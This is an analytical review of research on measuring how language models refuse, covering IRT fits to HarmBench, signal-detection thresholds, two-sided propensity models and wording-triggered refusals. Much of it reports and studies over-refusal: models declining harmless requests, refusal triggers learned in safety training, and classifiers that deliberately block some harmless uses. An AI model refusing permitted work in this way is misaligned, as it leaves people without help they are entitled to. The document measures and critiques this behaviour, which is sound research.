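HarmBench contains three kinds of request. In this dataset, 199 items ask directly for something harmful, 99 embed the request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a random fifth of the responses, predicted them with IRT models, and repeated this with five different splits. Some IRT models had a trait for each kind of request or each topic of harm, while others let every item depend on every trait. The last column of the table shows each loss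 as the typical (geometric mean) probability that the IRT model gave to the actual response.

| IRT model | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, two-parameter | 0.470 | 0.63 |
| One trait, equal discriminations | 0.330 | 0.72 |
| One trait, three-parameter | 0.322 | 0.72 |
| Two to ten traits, items unassigned | 0.282–0.287 | 0.75 |
| Three traits, one per kind of request | 0.258 | 0.77 |
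| Seven traits, one per topic of harm | 0.255 | 0.77 |

For comparison, predicting a 67% chance of passing for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

The figure of 0.470 makes the one-trait view look worse than it should. The two-parameter model contains the equal-discrimination model as a special case, so a successful fit should match the training responses at least as well. But the reported results imply a much lower log-likelihood for the two-parameter model (about −12,000) than for the simpler one (about −8,100), which suggests that the software missed a much better solution.

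The researchers' main comparison avoids this problem. They used the three-parameter model, which adds a minimum chance of passing each item, as the best case for one trait. Its loss was 0.322, compared with 0.258 for three traits, and the three-trait model had the lower loss on all five splits. A like-for-like comparison with equal discriminations gives almost the same gap, with a loss of 0.330 for one trait and 0.263 for three. One trait is therefore not enough to model the HarmBench responses in this sample.

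The results don't clearly show what the traits are. Grouping the requests into seven topics predicted the responses slightly better than grouping them into three kinds of request, but the researchers preferred the three kinds because they needed fewer parameters. The traits could divide by whether a request is direct or embedded, by topic, or partly by both.

Of the three traits, refusing direct requests and refusing scenario requests were the most closely correlated, at 0.785. Even so, if the traits are normally distributed, about one in five randomly chosen pairs of models would swap order depending on which of these two traits a benchmark measured. The copyright trait had correlations of 0.451 and 0.603 with the other two, so measuring it instead of either one would reverse about a third of pairs. Some items also separated OpenAI's models from Anthropic's when the models were matched on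 the single score.

### Copyright and memorisation

The copyright items probably stand apart because a model can pass them without refusing. A model must have memorised a song lyric to reproduce it, so one that complies with the request but has not memorised the lyric may produce no protected text and still pass. Stewart and colleagues offer memorisation as the likely explanation, though they did not measure what each model had memorised.

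Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method for finding out what individual benchmark questions measure, provides independent support. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, fitted a multidimensional IRT model to the results of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying which ability each benchmark was meant to test. The analysis found two main dimensions, which the researchers interpreted as safety and general reasoning. HarmBench's direct and scenario requests were associated with the safety dimension. Its copyright requests were more closely associated with general reasoning, as one would expect if success depends partly on what a model knows.

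Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright items and compared a one-trait model with one that had separate traits for direct and scenario requests. The two-trait model did better on all five splits, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293, but the typical probability assigned to the actual response rose by only about one percentage point, from 0.746 to 0.757. With the copyright items included, the gap in log-loss was 0.064, about four times as large, although that comparison used the three-parameter version of the one-trait model.

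A small but repeatable difference between direct and scenario requests therefore remains. It could come from two kinds of refusal, or from reading comprehension, because a scenario request gives the model more text to understand before it can recognise the harm. The researchers accept that better prediction does not by itself establish two distinct attributes.

Ai2's results suggest that the common part of refusal is broad. Six of its benchmarks consist mainly of harmful requests or jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Scores on all six correlated strongly with the safety dimension, with absolute values between 0.84 and 0.91 (the sign is arbitrary in such models). If refusing these requests involved several weakly related traits, one dimension could not track all six so closely.

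In the WildJailbreak benchmark, the 250 harmless prompts were more closely related to general reasoning than the 2,000 harmful ones were. Ai2's result is therefore some evidence that answering harmless requests is a separate ability, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that it was the opposite of refusal strictness on a single scale. Differences in the prompts may explain the disagreement, since a model may need to reason well to see that some harmless prompts are safe but only need to be lenient to answer others.

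Ai2's choice of benchmarks also influenced the result. Six of the 16 benchmarks test general reasoning, so a reasoning dimension was likely to appear, and a smaller division within refusal could easily have gone unnoticed. All the language models date from March 2025 or earlier.

### Declining to take a political side

Models also decline harmless requests, such as a request for their opinion on taxation. This may be a separate behaviour with its own causes, because a developer may want a chatbot to stay neutral on politics for reasons unrelated to preventing crime or injury.

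Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, built a two-stage IRT model that separates declining to answer from political leaning, so that a refusal doesn't count as a moderate opinion. They wrote 105 statements about American economic and social policy and collected open-ended responses from six language models. A judge model classified each response as one of four degrees of agreement or as a preference not to answer. The first stage is a two-parameter model of whether the language model declined. The second stage uses only the responses that took a position and estimates whether they leaned left or right.

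Two of the six models were the original GPT-3.5 and a small Llama. The other four were versions of these two that the researchers had trained further on either liberal or conservative material.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.55% declined | 55.02% declined |
| Liberal training | 0.42% | 3.54% |
| Conservative training | 1.66% | 12.56% |

Training in either political direction nearly eliminated declining to answer political questions. This shows that such declining is easy to change and is distinct from leaning left or right. The study did not test whether it is also distinct from refusing harmful requests, and the extra training could have weakened both. Wachter and colleagues cite work showing that further training can damage a model's safety behaviour.

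Their IRT results also rest on only six models, four of them descended from the other two. The researchers collected 105 responses per model for each statement and counted these as 630 respondents, but repeated responses can't make up for having so few models. The estimated trait may mainly separate original models from retrained ones. The researchers describe the work as a pilot study.

The effects of reasoning are a second sign that refusal may be several traits. In *Think Again!* (2025), GPT models declined opinion questions most often when asked for an immediate answer, and substantially less often when prompted to reason or reflect first. In the ten-language study of harmful requests, xAI's reasoning models gave far fewer unsafe responses than its non-reasoning models. If reasoning makes a model less likely to decline opinion questions and more likely to decline harmful requests, a single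 trait can't easily account for both. But the two studies used different models and different kinds of reasoning, so the contrast is only suggestive. A straightforward test would be to give the same large group of models both political and harmful requests and check whether the refusals are correlated, which none of these studies did.

### Why the studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal is mainly one trait, and the HarmBench audit concluded that it isn't. The conclusions differ partly because the two studies used different items. MultiJail has 18 categories of harm but none for copyright, so it lacks the items that separated most clearly in HarmBench. It also contains few harmless requests, although GPT-5.2 rated 45 of its 315 prompts as harmless or mostly so. Its categories are all topics, so the correlations between them would not reveal a division between direct and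 scenario requests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* fitted a separate one-trait model to each benchmark and did not compare these with models of several traits, so it can't show whether refusal is one trait or several.

The studies also tested different language models. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 closed models in various settings. The HarmBench audit included 48 closed models, with an average pass rate of 78%, and 33 open-weight models, with an average of 51%. A wider range of models usually strengthens the first factor, so it probably didn't produce the extra traits. The small number of models in the Stanford study matters more, because it would make a modest second trait hard to detect.

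The number of responses per prompt can also affect the size of the first factor. Zhang and colleagues simulated responses from a single trait and found that the first component explained only 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, 73% with ten and more than 85% with thirty. They used ten responses per prompt on MultiJail but only one on XSafety, which may partly explain XSafety's much lower eigenvalue ratio. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used one response per prompt, but each of their trait levels combines at least 200 items, which averages out most of the noise. Random noise can obscure a trait, but it can't make three traits consistently better than one at predicting hidden responses, so it doesn't explain the HarmBench result either.

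The studies differ most in their criteria for counting traits. Zhang and colleagues accepted one trait if the first eigenvalue was more than three times the second, whereas Stewart and colleagues asked whether extra traits improved prediction. The three HarmBench traits that Stewart and colleagues found would count as one under Zhang and colleagues' criterion. Their correlations (0.785, 0.603 and 0.451) give eigenvalues of about 2.24, 0.57 and 0.19, so the first is 3.9 times the second.

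The two sets of results therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both are consistent with a strong general tendency to refuse harmful requests, with smaller differences between kinds of request. Whether to call that one trait or several depends partly on what the measurement is for. A single score is good enough to rank models roughly, but it could mislead someone who needs to know how a model handles harmful requests embedded in long documents.

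Researchers could begin to settle the matter with existing data. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a public dataset from a Stanford laboratory, contains HELM Safety responses covering 81 models and all 400 items. Zhang and colleagues have also released their MultiJail responses. Applying both criteria to both datasets, with the copyright items left out, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method. The HELM responses would not show how models behave under attack, however, because HELM makes each request directly, while the original HarmBench uses 16 attack methods and a different classifier.

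In a decisive test, one large group of open and closed models would answer two sets of harmful requests, one direct and one set in scenarios. Each model would answer every request about ten times, and one judge model would score all the responses. Researchers could then hide some of each model's responses to scenario requests and predict them twice, once from its other scenario responses and once from its responses to an equally informative set of direct requests. If refusal is one trait, the two predictions should be equally accurate. If the scenario responses predict better, even for new scenarios with different wording and topics, then a single refusal level doesn't fully describe how models respond to scenario requests.

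## The case that refusal has a proper range rather than a maximum

On a benchmark of only harmful requests, more refusal always counts as better under the two-parameter model, because the probability of passing keeps rising with θ. The proper-range view is that a language model can refuse too much as well as too little. This view concerns which levels of refusal are good, so it is compatible with refusal being one trait or several.

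A model may refuse many harmless requests because its tendency to refuse is too strong, or because it can't distinguish them from harmful ones. Only the first problem concerns the strength of that tendency, so the two need separate measures.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on perception and memory, provides these measures. Applied to refusal, it assumes that a model in effect gives each request a harmfulness score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two distributions overlap, so no threshold avoids every error. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then

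d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) = 1.64. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between them, and a lower value means a greater readiness to refuse.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
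|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Model B | 80% | 14.5% | 1.90 | +0.11 |

Models A and B distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones equally well, but A has a lower threshold for refusing. A therefore looks safer on a benchmark of harmful requests, while B looks better on a benchmark of harmless ones. Raising A's threshold would give it the same results as B.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a proportion p of requests are harmful, and answering one of them is k times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The threshold that minimizes expected loss is then c = ln[(1 − p)/(pk)]/d′. With d′ = 1.90 and 1% of requests harmful, k = 100 puts the best threshold almost at the midpoint, where a model refuses 83% of harmful requests and 17% of harmless ones. With k = 1,000, the best threshold is −1.22, where it refuses 98% of harmful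 requests and 61% of harmless ones. The proper level of refusal therefore depends on how often users make harmful requests and on a judgement about how bad it is to answer them, as well as on the model.

Developers make such choices deliberately. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a report on the model's testing and safeguards), Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin because of the model's increased cyber capabilities. The classifiers that guard the model would therefore still block some harmless uses.

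### What system prompts change

If threshold and sensitivity are separate properties, we should be able to change one without affecting the other much. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested this with 72 system prompts and 13 models. The prompts told models to prioritize different things, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Ten open-weight models answered 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest under each prompt.

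Average c was 0.30 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. Average d′ changed less, from 2.46 with the answer-first prompts to 2.25 with prompts that told models to rely on evidence, and most other differences in d′ were not significant. Making the instructions more explicit and adding a rule for uncertain cases lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but did not significantly change d′.

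Sensitivity varied far more between models than between prompts. Among the ten open-weight models, d′ ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 3.02 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. With a threshold at the midpoint, the Llama model would refuse 69% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones, while Gemma would refuse 93% and 7%. The other three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each, too few to rank them reliably.

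The absolute values should be read with caution because the judge model counted only outright refusals. Declining a harmful request and offering a safe alternative was scored as a failure to refuse, which lowers d′ for models that often respond that way. The judge's labels also matched a human rater's on only 72 of 105 responses, and most of the disagreements involved safe alternatives. The comparison between prompts is more reliable, although prompts that encourage safe alternatives could still change the measured threshold without making a model more likely to assist with harm.

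Thresholds are also hard to compare across benchmarks. Suppose researchers replace Model B's harmless requests with more alarming ones, and it now refuses 40% of them instead of 14.5%. Its c falls from +0.11 to −0.29 and its d′ from 1.90 to 1.10, though the model hasn't changed. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem when studying a related decision, whether using a tool is warranted. They described simple physical situations, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room, and calculated by rule how much the tool would help, which gave every model the same scale with a fixed zero.

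On this scale, two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of zero, one too reluctant to act and the other too ready. The researchers also shifted models' thresholds by retraining them, without a significant change in sensitivity. But a model's threshold on their test did not consistently predict its threshold on other benchmarks. These results suggest that a threshold can be a stable setting within one kind of task but may not carry over to another. A comparable scale for refusal would need a rule for calculating how harmful a request is, which is much harder to write than a rule about humidifiers.

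### The trade-off across models

Lowering a model's refusal threshold without changing its sensitivity makes it refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Across models, the pattern depends on how they differ. If they differ mainly in threshold, those that refuse more harmful requests will also refuse more harmless ones. If they differ mainly in sensitivity, the more sensitive ones will refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Differences in both can leave the two refusal rates uncorrelated.

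This helps explain why published results conflict. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a strong trade-off across 32 models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and over-refusal rates. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of 21 open-weight models, found almost no relationship between over-refusal and unsafe compliance (r = −0.032). The table gives the audit's results for five models on OR-Bench.

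| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The audit's conclusion that the two errors are effectively independent depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both. Across the other 20 models, the published error rates have a correlation of about −0.40, a moderate trade-off, though one that size could arise by chance in so small a sample (p ≈ 0.08). Qwen-2.5-7B made few errors of either kind, so a model can avoid much of the trade-off through better sensitivity. Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, responded safely to harmful requests at a high rate and had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

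The figures for unsafe answers are less certain than those for over-refusal. The two judge models in the audit gave over-refusal rates that correlated at 0.990 across models and benchmarks, but unsafe-compliance rates that correlated at only 0.356. An answer that corrects a harmful premise also counts as safe even though the model did not refuse, so these rates can't be converted into d′ and c. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found negative correlations between benchmarks of harmful and harmless requests, which are better evidence that models differ in threshold.

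### An item with two bounds

Signal detection theory summarises a whole benchmark, whereas *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives each item its own proper range. The paper covers propensities, which are tendencies a system can have too much or too little of. Each item has a lower bound b_l and an upper bound b_u, and a system with a propensity θ between them should usually succeed.

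The starting point is a product of two logistic curves,

σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

The first curve rises as θ passes the lower bound, and the second falls as θ passes the upper bound, so their product rises to a peak and then falls. The product alone peaks too low. With bounds of −1 and 1 and a slope of a = 1, each curve equals 0.73 at θ = 0, so a system in the middle of the range would succeed only 53% of the time. A narrower range would lower the peak further. The researchers argue that a narrow range should mean fewer propensity levels lead to success, not that a system at the right level is less likely to succeed.

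They therefore make two adjustments. If r is half the width of the range, they replace the slope with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which is much steeper for narrow ranges and close to a for wide ones. Then they divide by the height of the peak:

P = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)².

For the item with bounds of −1 and 1, r = 1, a′ = e (about 2.72) and the divisor is 0.88. At θ = 0 the probability of success is exactly 1. At the upper bound, θ = 1, it is 0.996 × 0.5 / 0.88 = 0.57. At θ = 2 the second curve is down to 0.062 and the probability is 0.07. The probability is symmetrical around θ = 0, so it is also 0.57 at θ = −1 and 0.07 at θ = −2. When a = 1, the probability at a bound is always between 0.50 and 0.57, so each bound means roughly what difficulty means in the ordinary model.

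Letting b_u go to infinity removes the upper bound and makes the second curve equal to 1 everywhere. The width also becomes infinite, so a′ returns to a and the divisor to 1. The model then reduces to σ(a(θ − b_l)), the ordinary two-parameter model. Removing the lower bound instead gives σ(a(b_u − θ)), the ordinary model with a negative discrimination.

Refusal could fit this scheme as follows, where a higher θ means a greater readiness to refuse. The bounds are invented for illustration, and the base slope is 1 throughout.

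| Request | Successful response | Bounds | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: how to poison a neighbour | Refusal | −1 and none | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Harmless: how to kill a Python process | Full answer | none and 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Borderline: how to ignite a firework charge from a distance | Safety guidance without the technical figures | −1 and 1 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

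Only the borderline request needs two bounds. Ordinary IRT can handle the harmful and harmless requests if the analyst allows negative discriminations, and a model with an intermediate θ will get the best average score on a benchmark that mixes them. For the two in the table, the average is 0.73 at θ = 0 and 0.61 at θ = −2 or 2. The objection that IRT rewards unlimited refusal therefore applies to benchmarks with only harmful requests, not to IRT itself. The two-sided model is needed when a model can fail the same request by refusing too much or too little, which is increasingly common now that developers train models to give safe partial answers.

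The table also shows an awkward result of the normalisation. At θ = 0, a model has a 0.73 chance of success when it can fail in only one direction, but is certain to succeed when it can fail in two. A probability of exactly 1 is also a risky assumption for language models, because their answers vary between runs. A single failure on the borderline item would reduce the likelihood of θ = 0 to zero.

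A larger problem is that the model has only one number for each system. In the table, the log-odds of refusing the harmful request are 2 higher than those of refusing the harmless one, whatever the value of θ. This implies that all language models are equally good at telling the two apart, but Gupta and Tanwisuth measured large differences in d′. θ can represent the threshold, but sensitivity needs a second trait, such as a capability for recognising harm. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues combine propensities with capabilities when they predict performance, and they mention a second propensity parameter for each system as a possible extension.

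### Tests on other propensities

The researchers did not test the two-sided model on refusal. They tested it on a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. Ultracrepidarianism is the closest to refusal because a system with too little of it withholds answers it could give, but it does so out of doubt rather than because answering could cause harm.

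They wrote 1,412 multiple-choice items and gave them to 12 language models, using system prompts to request seven levels of each propensity, from −3 to +3. In most cases, the estimated θ correlated with the requested level at 0.9 or more. Exceptions included introversion in Nvidia's Nemotron, where the correlation was 0.12. The results show that the method can detect a tendency that researchers have induced, but they are weaker evidence that it can measure the smaller differences between models in ordinary use.

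To test prediction on new tasks, the researchers predicted which of 360 questions about accompanying texts each model would get right. Half of the questions could not be answered from their text. Predictions from 18 capability ratings of each question had an average AUC of 0.67 to 0.69, depending on the level of ultracrepidarianism requested. Adding the question's bounds for ultracrepidarianism raised the AUC by just under 0.02. On six existing benchmarks, adding bounds for three propensities improved prediction by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor (p = 0.007), but by only 0.0015 when it was not.

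These gains are small, and they come from the bounds rather than the hill-shaped curve. The predictor was a random forest, a general-purpose method that can use the annotations in any way that helps. In most comparisons it did better with both bounds than with the midpoint alone, which supports describing an item by a range. The midpoint alone is not enough because it is zero both for a question on which the propensity is irrelevant and for one that requires perfect neutrality.

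In October 2026 an overlapping team published a much larger set of materials, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), with 8,376 items covering 28 propensities drawn mostly from human psychology. These include agreeableness, conformity, security and ultracrepidarianism, but not refusal. The items also don't test the central feature of the two-sided model, a range that stops short of both ends of the scale, because the team designed every item's range to reach one end.

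### Who sets the bounds

In the two-sided approach, a language model sets the bounds by reading a rubric, whereas ordinary IRT estimates difficulties from the tested models' responses. GPT-4.1 first decided which option was unbiased. It then worked down from zero, judging whether a system at −1, then −2, then −3 would still choose that option more than half the time, and repeated the process upwards. The scale therefore doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample. This is a great advantage, because such dependence is a serious weakness of the refusal studies with few independent models.

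The disadvantage is that an error in the bounds becomes an error in θ. Romero and colleagues had GPT-4o write each item for a target range and GPT-5.1 annotate the item without seeing the target. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. But for a system at θ = 1.5, moving the upper bound of the worked item by one level, from 1 to 2, raises the predicted chance of success from 0.23 to 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that agreement would not prove the bounds right, because the items and annotations both derive from the same rubrics, which leaves no ground truth about the proper range.

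The hardest step for refusal is the first, deciding which response is unbiased. Risk aversion has an outside standard, because arithmetic shows that a guaranteed $500 is worth more on average than a 75.2% chance of $515. No calculation settles whether a chatbot should help someone get round an unjust rule, the kind of request that *Blind Refusal* examines. Such requests involve breaking a rule, so they are not harmless in XSTest's sense, but refusing all of them would treat every rule as legitimate. Two annotators with different views of authority could read the same rubric and set different bounds, and the models' responses could not show which annotator was right.

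Ordinary refusal benchmarks depend on similar judgements, since someone has to label each request as harmful or harmless before scoring. The two-sided model requires a finer judgement, so annotators have more to disagree about. Researchers could have people with different views set the bounds separately, then check whether the models' estimated refusal levels, not just their pass rates, change with the annotator.

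## The case that refusals follow wording rather than a trait

The first three views assume that a model responds mainly to what a request asks for. On the wording view, it responds largely to surface cues, features of wording that can change without changing what is asked. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, so a model may learn to associate refusing with the words and phrases in those requests, even those that didn't make the requests harmful.

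If refusals follow wording, a model's refusal rate mostly reflects how many refusal cues a benchmark's wording contains and how many of them the model has learned. Benchmark writers could raise or lower the rate by changing their vocabulary. If models had learned different cues, changing the vocabulary could also change their rankings.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

XSTest was an early test of this idea. Its harmless questions fall into ten types, each resembling harmful requests in a different way. Röttger and colleagues wrote the harmful counterparts by changing these questions as little as possible. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 28% of questions with ambiguous words ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), 40% of those with a harmless target ("What's the best way to gut a fish?"), and 96% of those set in a harmless context, such as a video game.

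The researchers suggest that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training, but they couldn't check this because Meta had not published the training data. Some of the refusals also don't look like simple reactions to a word. When the researchers asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 acknowledged the context but still declined to help with killing "whether in a video game or in real life".

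The contrast pairs count against the strictest version of the wording view. If the alarming verb alone determined whether a model refused, the model would refuse both questions in a pair equally often. Llama 2's full refusal rate was 61.5 percentage points higher for harmful questions than for harmless ones, so it was responding to more than the words they shared.

Other models come closer to the strict version. Weidener and colleagues used a statistic called Youden's J to measure a similar gap for protein-design requests. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models they tested, but its J was near zero, so it hardly distinguished dangerous requests from acceptable ones. It may have been reacting to the topic rather than to particular words.

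### How safety training creates refusal triggers

Two papers from 2026 tested the training explanation directly by training models. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines refusal triggers as the harmless cues left in a harmful training request after the harmful part is removed. One training request was about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Its harmless remainder was about how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

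The researchers began with a version of Llama 3 that almost never refused requests. It refused 3.6% of these harmless remainders. After they trained it on a mix of harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with answers, it refused 71.4%. To see what the model had learned, they had GPT-4o reword the remainders in three steps.

| Harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after training |
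|---|---|---|
| Original remainder | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content in different words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One detail may be dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Any details may be dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

The second row matters more for the wording view than the fall from 71.4% to 45.4%, which the researchers emphasise. It shows that changing the words while keeping the content made almost no difference. The model seems to have associated refusal with situations, such as retrieving documents from an office, more than with exact phrases. Such situations are still a poor guide to harm, but rewording a benchmark with synonyms would not remove the association.

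Training also made the model refuse more in general. In a comparison that used the same kind of ordinary requests, it refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, which have little in common with harmful requests. When the researchers replaced about 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 based on the harmless remainders, refusals of the maths problems fell to 1%, and refusals of everyday dialogue requests fell from 57% to 21%. With examples based on the loosest rewordings, the model refused 60% of the dialogue requests. The harmless examples therefore had to resemble the harmful ones closely to reduce refusals much. However, Xue and colleagues identified refusals by phrase matching and tested only small, older models.

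Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used the same harmful training requests with two kinds of response. One kind opened with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason, and the other gave only the reason. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training with the stock refusals and 71% after training with reasons alone. It complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench in both cases, but on a second harmful set it complied with 6% without the stock refusals and 2% with them.

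Repeating one stock response was part of the reason the model answered fewer harmless questions. When the researchers replaced the stock refusal with "Thank you for asking!", the model still answered only 44% of the harmless questions. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share answered from 39% to 55%.

Kim and Kim also tested whether they could attach refusal to a chosen word. They trained five more versions of the model, each with its own word, and added the stock refusal only to responses to harmful requests containing that word. They then gave every version 50 harmless questions for each of the five words. The third column below averages the four versions in which the stock refusal was paired with one of the other words.

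| Word in the harmless question | Answered: no stock refusals in training | Answered: stock refusal tied to another word | Answered: stock refusal tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

This is the most direct evidence that training can tie refusal to a word. The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because the models answered fewer "money" questions whichever word the researchers chose. Those columns differ by between 6 points for "money" and 16.5 for "shoot". With 50 questions per word, 6 points is only three questions, but all five differences are in the expected direction. The effect is limited, since four of the five models still answered most of the questions containing their word.

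Released models show a similar sensitivity. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the ten-language study) took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight open models. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points, so chance variation between runs can't explain the result.

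The researchers also ranked a large vocabulary by how strongly each word pushed a model towards refusal. Correlations between different models' rankings ranged from 0.29 to 0.81. A benchmark's choice of words could therefore favour one model over another, although the models shared some of their highest-ranked words.

### Frequent refusals and inconsistent refusals

A model that rarely refuses can still be inconsistent, answering one phrasing of a request and refusing another. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tried to measure this inconsistency separately from the refusal rate. They took 2,000 prompts from three over-refusal benchmarks and generated five paraphrases of each by changing the words, the tone or the strength of alarming terms. After filtering, their dataset, ParaGuard, contained about 10,000 prompts.

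For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it accepted. They gave each pair of refused and accepted prompts a confusion score,

CS = 0.4D + 0.1S + 0.5P.

D is the average distance between the model's numerical representations of the words in the two prompts. S is the average difference in the probabilities the model assigns to those words. P is the difference in how well the model predicts each prompt as a whole, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refused prompt's confusion index is the average over its five pairs. A model's confusion rate is the share of its refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.

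| Model | Refusal rate | Average confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, 499 and 500, but their confusion rates differed by a factor of about 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses and how consistently it refuses are separate properties.

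The conclusion is plausible, but the factor of 100 comes mostly from the cut-off. The two models' average indices differ by only 0.067. Mistral's average is just below the cut-off of 0.75, so many of its prompts pass, while Qwen's average is more than two standard deviations below the cut-off. If the indices followed normal distributions with the reported averages and standard deviations, the confusion rates would be about 37% for Mistral and 1% for Qwen. The index also depends on each model's word representations and predictions, so a small difference between models may have nothing to do with refusal.

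A more basic problem is that D, S and P all measure differences, so a pair scores higher when the accepted prompt is less like the refused one. But a model contradicts itself most clearly when it accepts one prompt and refuses a nearly identical one. The accepted prompts can also come from anywhere in the dataset, not only from paraphrases of the same original. A simpler measure would be the share of the 2,000 originals for which a model answered some versions and refused others.

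The paraphrases may not be equivalent either. ParaGuard accepted a paraphrase if a small language model scored its similarity to the original at 0.60 or higher, where identical texts score 1. That is a loose threshold for treating two requests as the same, especially when some rewrites deliberately strengthen the alarming terms. Phrase matching adds further errors, and most of the tested models are old or small. ParaGuard is better evidence that inconsistency should be measured separately than of how inconsistent any particular model is.

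### The precedent of personality tests

Psychologists have long known that people's answers can reflect the form of a question as well as its content. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so test designers mix forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things" in a test of neuroticism, with reverse-keyed ones, such as "I keep my cool". A neurotic person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, whereas someone who tends to agree with any statement will agree with both.

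Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this design to separate trait from response style in 56 language models. If θ is a respondent's trait level, b their general tendency towards one end of the scale, and m the scale's midpoint, the expected averages are

forward-keyed items: θ + b, and reverse-keyed items: 2m − θ + b.

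A change in the trait raises one average and lowers the other, while a change in response style raises or lowers both. The correlation ρ between the two averages across respondents is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in style. The share of the differences due to style is (1 + ρ)/2.

On a 300-item personality test, the correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models. Response style accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of those between models. More capable models had less of this bias but still had some.

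The biased tests could still look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking, and found that the models' answers were most consistent on those with few or no reverse-keyed items. Consistency fell to about zero on balanced scales, and its correlation with the share of reverse-keyed items was −0.95.

A benchmark with only harmful requests resembles a scale with no reverse-keyed items, and adding harmless requests serves the same purpose as adding reverse-keyed items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found correlations of 0.67 to 0.77 between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. By a rough calculation using Meyer and colleagues' formula, about 85% of the differences between models would come from a general readiness to refuse and only 15% from how well they tell the two kinds of request apart.

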